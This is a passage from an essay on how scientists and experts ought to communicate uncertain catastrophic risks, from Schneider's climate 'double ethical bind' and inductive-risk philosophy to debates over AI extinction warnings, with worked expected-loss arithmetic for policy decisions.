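Critics have usually quoted the passage without its ending. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) compares the original with a version from a *Detroit News* editorial, which also left out the phrase "double ethical bind" and scientists' promise to tell the whole truth. The shortened version reads like advice to frighten people, and Schneider told the blog that it was "a major misquote".

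In a physicists' newsletter in March 1996, Julian Simon, the economist who won a bet with Paul Ehrlich about metal prices, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor so only after the issue had gone to print. Schneider (1996) replied that he had been criticising soundbite journalism and had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means.

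Schneider had two remedies for the bind. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He liked to compare a region's summer weather to a roll of dice with 120 faces. Greenhouse gases erase some cold faces and replace them with warm ones. Nobody can tell from one hot summer whether the dice are loaded, so the metaphor includes a caveat. The other was to back up every short statement with longer articles and books that gave the details.

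He also wanted scientists to separate the scientific questions of "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from "what to do", which is a choice about values. By 2001 he had three rules for scientists who advocate policies, according to Stanford University's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (2001). They should become aware of their own values by seeking criticism from colleagues, give numbers while labeling speculation as such, and avoid hype. He said fear might make people more likely to act but should not be one of a researcher's tools.

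A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) saw no substantial difference between the full quotation and the short one. Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, argues that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence policy.

The critics have a point about the 1989 wording. If scientists must balance honesty against effectiveness, they may sometimes have to give up a little honesty, and in 1988 Schneider had described "uneasy trade-offs among worthy but conflicting values". His later rules do not allow this. It also counts in his favour that in 1986 he co-wrote the reappraisal of nuclear winter that undercut a warning many scientists were campaigning on. Curry's way out has a drawback that Schneider himself pointed out, which is that scientists who stay silent leave the public to learn about their field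 from people who may know less about it.

### Inductive risk

Schneider assumed that a careful scientist can separate the odds from the values. Some philosophers doubt it. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm each error would do. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel, but the best-known version of the argument is a six-page paper, Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has four steps:

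1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

Rudner's example is a drug with a toxic ingredient. Before accepting that the dose is not lethal, we would want to be much surer than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A formula shows how the harm sets the threshold. Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis does harm A, and wrongly rejecting it does harm B. If its probability is p, accepting it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected harm of p × B. Accepting does less harm when

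p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly clearing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly condemning it, the threshold for clearing it is 99.9%. If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, the threshold for passing them is 80%.

Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first nuclear test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later wrote that the scientists had shown that such a disaster was impossible, so no threshold was needed.

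Values can affect scientific work well before anyone announces a conclusion. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, gives the example of a 1978 study in which rats received one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, or none. After two years, researchers examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer may lead to needless regulation, while counting it as healthy may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s found lower cancer rates and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

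### Leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In his example, a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, so the whole batch is probably, but not certainly, safe. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis that the batch is safe would serve one of them badly, so the scientist should give both the probability and let each apply their own threshold.

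Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% must accept the hypothesis that it is 98%, which takes another judgement about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that his view had serious difficulties. One was that physics textbooks state laws without attaching a probability to them.

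Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can report uncertain findings without exact probabilities by weakening a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns". They can say that an outcome is possible, that they cannot rule it out, or that a result holds under certain assumptions. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells a government that nobody can forecast the effects of a policy, lists the effects that remain possible, and leaves elected politicians to decide how cautious to be. He cites the IPCC's guidance to its authors as a model. It distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and suggests a suitable kind of statement for each.

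Betz's critics reply that scientists cannot avoid every choice by hedging. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to translate claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion about science advisers in general. Suppose a scientist thinks the chance of a disaster is between 5% and 15%. On the IPCC's scale, the scientist must choose between "very unlikely" (0–10%) and "unlikely" (0–33%), and it would be odd to choose without considering which mistake would do more harm.

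The most cautious hedges can also be the most alarming. "It is possible that AI will kill everyone" is easy to defend, and so is the biologists' statement that nuclear war might cause human extinction because the possibility "cannot be excluded". Both satisfy Betz's standard, but both describe a worst case without saying how likely it is. A scientist who has even a rough idea of the probability should therefore give it. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* adds a reason that applies especially to forecasts of catastrophe, since its argument supports hedging when an unhedged claim relies on standards that the public does not widely share.

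Inductive risk gives scientists a reason to investigate a possible catastrophe on weak evidence, but it does not entitle them to describe that evidence as strong. Douglas herself insists that evidence and values are different, even if they mix in practice. Jeffrey's advice is probably the best working rule, although no one can follow it perfectly.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks public debate often dismisses dangers too easily. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he states the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

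His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned their managers about the seals six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

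Price then applies the principle to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and compared such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Price points out that leading researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had raised these concerns, and that the editors could not have had comparable expertise on the other side. He argues that those who want to dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it. He takes no position on how large the risk is and wants researchers to work on present and future harms together.

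Price's criticism of the word "fearmongering" is fair, because using it accuses people of bad faith without showing that they are wrong. His objection to the editors' wish for more attention to present harms is weaker because, as he acknowledges, money and time are limited. Price co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risks, so he has a stake in the subject, but his argument does not depend on trusting him.

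A harder objection is that if a big enough loss makes any probability worth worrying about, people can justify almost anything by imagining a bigger loss. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a fantastic reward for the victim's wallet. The victim doubts the promise, but the mugger can always offer more, until even a one-in-a-trillion chance seems worth the money. Price grants that the objection is reasonable but answers that decision-makers have to rely on experts to tell serious dangers from fantasies. He adds that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, though he cites a survey of people who work on AI risk, who might be expected to give high numbers. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study provide better evidence, because even their estimate of 0.12% is about one chance in 800.

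Both sides of a debate can appeal to enormous stakes, as in Pascal's mugging. Someone who wants to slow AI down can point to extinction, and someone who wants to speed it up can point to the lives that a cure for ageing might save. If imagined stakes justify opposite policies equally well, they justify neither, and people have to go back to arguing about how probable each outcome is.

The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues made a further point in 2010 that should worry people who dismiss risks confidently. Suppose that a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the real chance is 1%. The total is then

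(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. For the same reason, a very low estimate needs more than one clever argument behind it.

### Deciding whether to act

A simple formula separates what someone believes about a risk from what they should do about it. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of the risk that a measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

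p × r × L > C

Suppose a measure removes 10% of the risk and the loss would be 1,000 times the measure's cost. If the probability of the loss is 2%, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2 times the cost, so the measure is worthwhile. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected benefit is a tenth of the cost. The break-even probability is C / (r × L), where C is the cost, r is the fraction of the risk removed and L is the loss. Here it is 1%.

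| Loss, as a multiple of the measure's cost | Lowest probability that justifies a measure removing 10% of the risk |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |

Higher stakes can justify acting on a lower probability, but they do not make the catastrophe more probable. Jeffrey illustrated this with one of Plato's dialogues, in which Meno doubts that inquiry can produce knowledge. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of seeking it, inquiry makes sense even if the chance of success is about one in 1,000. Socrates can therefore commit to inquiry without believing that he will succeed.

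A campaigner who exaggerates a probability because the stakes are so high counts the stakes twice, since an official weighing the risk already multiplies its probability by the size of the loss. For example, a measure may be worth its cost only if the probability is at least 1%. If the best estimate is 0.2% but the campaigner reports 2%, an official who relies on that figure will approve the measure, although its expected benefit is a fifth of its cost. The campaigner has effectively made the decision for the official, and the money may come from protection against another risk whose advocates reported it honestly. Understating the probability causes the opposite error. An official who hears 0.1% when the best estimate is 2% will reject a measure worth twice its cost.

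Officials also need the range of estimates, not just a central one. If the break-even probability is 10%, the measure isn't worth taking at the nuclear experts' median of 5%, but it is at the 18.5% or more that a quarter of them gave. The two groups in the AI study, at 20% and 0.12%, fall on either side of a 1% threshold. An official who has both estimates and gives the concerned group's a weight of only 5% gets an average of 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12%, or about 1.1%, just enough to act.

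Warnings tend to focus on p and L and neglect r, the share of the risk that a measure removes, which is often the least certain of the three. If the measure in the example removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. A measure can also increase the risk, which makes r negative. Mike Johnson's argument that a moratorium would give China the lead implies a negative r if he means that a less careful developer would win the race.

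The formula assumes that people can measure the loss and the cost in the same units, and that a small chance of a huge loss is no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size. For extinction, someone also has to decide whether L covers only people alive today or also those who might have lived later. These are value judgements, which is a good reason to let the public and its representatives make them openly instead of leaving them implicit in an expert's estimate.

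### How much experts should disclose

Many writers on science advice think experts have a duty to state their uncertainty. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, experts owe decision-makers "candid assessments of what they do and do not know", because knowledge is of little practical use to people who cannot tell how sound it is. Excessive caution can also do harm if it lets other people's overstated claims win.

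In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014), the political scientist Robert Keohane, the political theorist Melissa Lane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer set out five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and a clear statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. The principles can conflict. They warned that the gap in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range could have led some audiences to underestimate the danger. Keohane and colleagues hold that some principles matter in themselves, while others are only means to an end and can be traded against one another. They regard honesty as essential to science. On this view, a speaker with 20 seconds could say "somewhere between 1% and 20%" and leave out how the experts reached their figures, but could not report the 20% alone.

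In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He reasons that many people idealise research, so seeing how scientists really work may lead them to distrust sound conclusions. In 2009 hackers published emails between climate scientists that contained blunt remarks and talk of a "trick" for presenting data. Many readers took them as evidence of fraud, though official inquiries found none.

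Denying a *basic* obligation does not permit lying, because scientists may have other reasons to tell the truth. In later work on scientific deceit, John (2021) discusses a British ethical code that tells scientists not to mislead people knowingly or let others mislead them. He calls such deceit "wishful speaking". A scientist who overstated a probability to get a treaty signed would be a clear example.

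Critics think John underrates the public. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, begins a reply with a survey published in 1961, in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Their reasons included fears about how patients would react, which Moore calls unsubstantiated. When researchers repeated the survey in 1977, 97% of doctors preferred to tell patients. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's view as a form of paternalism, and Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that science journalism shows the weakness of his case.

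John's argument is stronger for the inner workings of research than for its conclusions. A government can use a sound estimate without reading every email behind it, but it needs the range to use the formula above. Experiments also suggest that giving a range does little harm to trust. Secrecy has drawbacks too. The inquiries into the hacked emails criticised the scientists' lack of openness, and people may reasonably suspect that an expert who hides a doubt has hidden other things.

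### Fear, warning and reassurance

An accurate message can still harm its audience. In *Fear Appeals in Social Marketing* (2004), Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb raised the ethical concern that frightening health advertisements can leave the people most at risk chronically anxious, while making others complacent because the message does not seem to be about them. Better-off and better-educated people also respond more readily, so a campaign that works on average may widen health inequalities. Short laboratory studies can easily miss these effects.

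These concerns also apply to long-term risks, and the first is probably worse there. A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement can try to quit, but a teenager who hears that everyone may die by 2030 can do very little. Campaigners therefore have a particular responsibility to say what would help and how likely it is to help. They should also consider who will see their message, because a widely shared clip is harder to avoid than a leaflet.

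People need not avoid stating frightening facts. A doctor who tells a patient about a malignant tumour will cause fear, but most patients would object to a doctor who kept quiet. Causing fear is justified when the account of the danger is accurate. It is manipulative when an author who believes the chance is 2% writes a story that suggests near-certainty, or when an author picks details to stop readers from thinking about the odds.

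Silence and reassurance can do as much harm as alarm. After months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila in early 2009, a civil protection official told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. About a week later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people, and relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of official reassurances. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. Two years later an appeals court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but the official could have given a calibrated statement that a large earthquake was still unlikely, though the tremors had made it somewhat more likely.

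In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers at AI companies of phrasing their fears carefully in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing them openly in private. If that is true, the public has been getting a softened version of what insiders think. An employee whose estimate of the risk is as high as Evan Hubinger's has a strong reason to publish it, labelled as a personal judgement.

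The standard also applies to people who think the danger is small. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Coxon with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), which assures a worried television presenter, and its readers, that they need not fear extinction within five years. Marcus gives a substantive reason, that he has never seen a convincing account of how AI would kill everyone. But readers can't tell whether "you don't need to worry" means one chance in 100 or one in a billion, which are very different risks.

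### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

Companies that build AI may profit when people believe it is extremely powerful. *Nature*'s editors made this charge in 2023, and several writers revived it after Coxon's post. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock-market listings worth around a trillion dollars. Investors who pay such prices want the most powerful technology in history, and one that could end civilisation sounds powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks a warning can be sincere and also work as advertising, and he does not accuse Coxon of lying.

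Marcus thinks a decade of extinction warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each new scare. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public, and that journalists have too readily assumed that the people who build a technology know best what it will do to the world.

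Coxon had already denied the charge, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up shares, which supports his denial. Marcus, though scornful, thinks Coxon is a useful witness to what people at the companies believe, and criticises opponents for spreading falsehoods about how long Coxon worked there. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely and has called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Ball himself notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking were warning about AI years ago, and neither had an AI product to sell. This makes it hard to believe that the industry invented the story, though it may well have learned to benefit from it.

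Marcus's claim about investment is plausible but hard to test. AI companies also attracted money because their products improved and their revenue grew, and nobody knows how much they would have raised without the talk of extinction. The message tests suggest that warning of extinction is a poor way to win over the general public, but investors may respond differently. Shares were also falling when company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, whereas a successful sales pitch would be expected to raise them.

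A speaker's interests matter mainly because they affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose an executive would issue a warning 60% of the time whether or not the danger were real, because warnings are good for business. The warning is then no evidence of danger. Now suppose a researcher with nothing to gain would resign in protest 10% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it were not. The resignation is then five times as likely if the danger is real, so it should make the listener think the danger more probable.

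Interests also affect people who play the danger down. A company that hopes to avoid regulation has reason to call the risk remote, and so does a politician who has promised growth. Columnists on both sides attract more readers by sounding certain. Price advises expecting attacks on the character and motives of people who give unwelcome warnings, and filtering them out unless they bear on the credibility of the warning. The best way to do that is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as outside tests of AI systems.

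### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to weigh its risks before much evidence exists. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

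Schneider had described the same choice in 1988. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, he wrote that waiting to be certain that the climate dice were loaded risked a much larger dose of climate change. He considered both "act now" and "wait for more evidence" to be value judgements that science could not settle.

The formula can show what the choice depends on. Take the measure that removes 10% of a risk, with a probability of 2% and a loss of 1,000 times its cost. Acting now costs 1 unit and leaves 90% of an expected loss of 20 units, for a total of

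1 + (0.9 × 20) = 19

Now suppose that waiting would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, and that the government would pay for the measure only if it is. If the measure still worked as well after the delay, the expected total would be

(0.02 × 1) + (0.9 × 20) = 18.02

so waiting would be better. If the delay reduced the measure's effect from 10% of the risk to 3%, the total would be

(0.02 × 1) + (0.97 × 20) = 19.42

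and acting now would be better. The two are equal when the measure keeps about half of its effect.

This example favors waiting because it assumes the truth will be known in time. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be scored in the usual way, and conclusive proof would come only with the catastrophe itself. A delay that brings no useful information can only save money that the government would have been right to spend. So a government that chooses to wait should be able to say what evidence it expects, when it expects it, and what it will do if that evidence points to danger.

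Some measures ease the dilemma because they produce evidence. Requiring companies to report accidents, open their models to outside testers and protect employees who speak out costs far less than stopping development, and it helps governments judge whether stronger rules are necessary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) argues that regulators should actively seek evidence in this way, because a high standard of proof tends to favour companies that control the data and would like to delay regulation.

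Governments can also decide in advance what would make them tighten or relax a rule. A law might require extra safeguards once a model passes a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and drop them if outside testers find no danger over several years. People who disagree about the odds of extinction could still agree on such a test, although developers would have an incentive to make their models look less capable. Choosing the threshold involves a value judgement, so legislators should debate it openly, and the scientists who advise them should say how likely the test is to miss a real danger.
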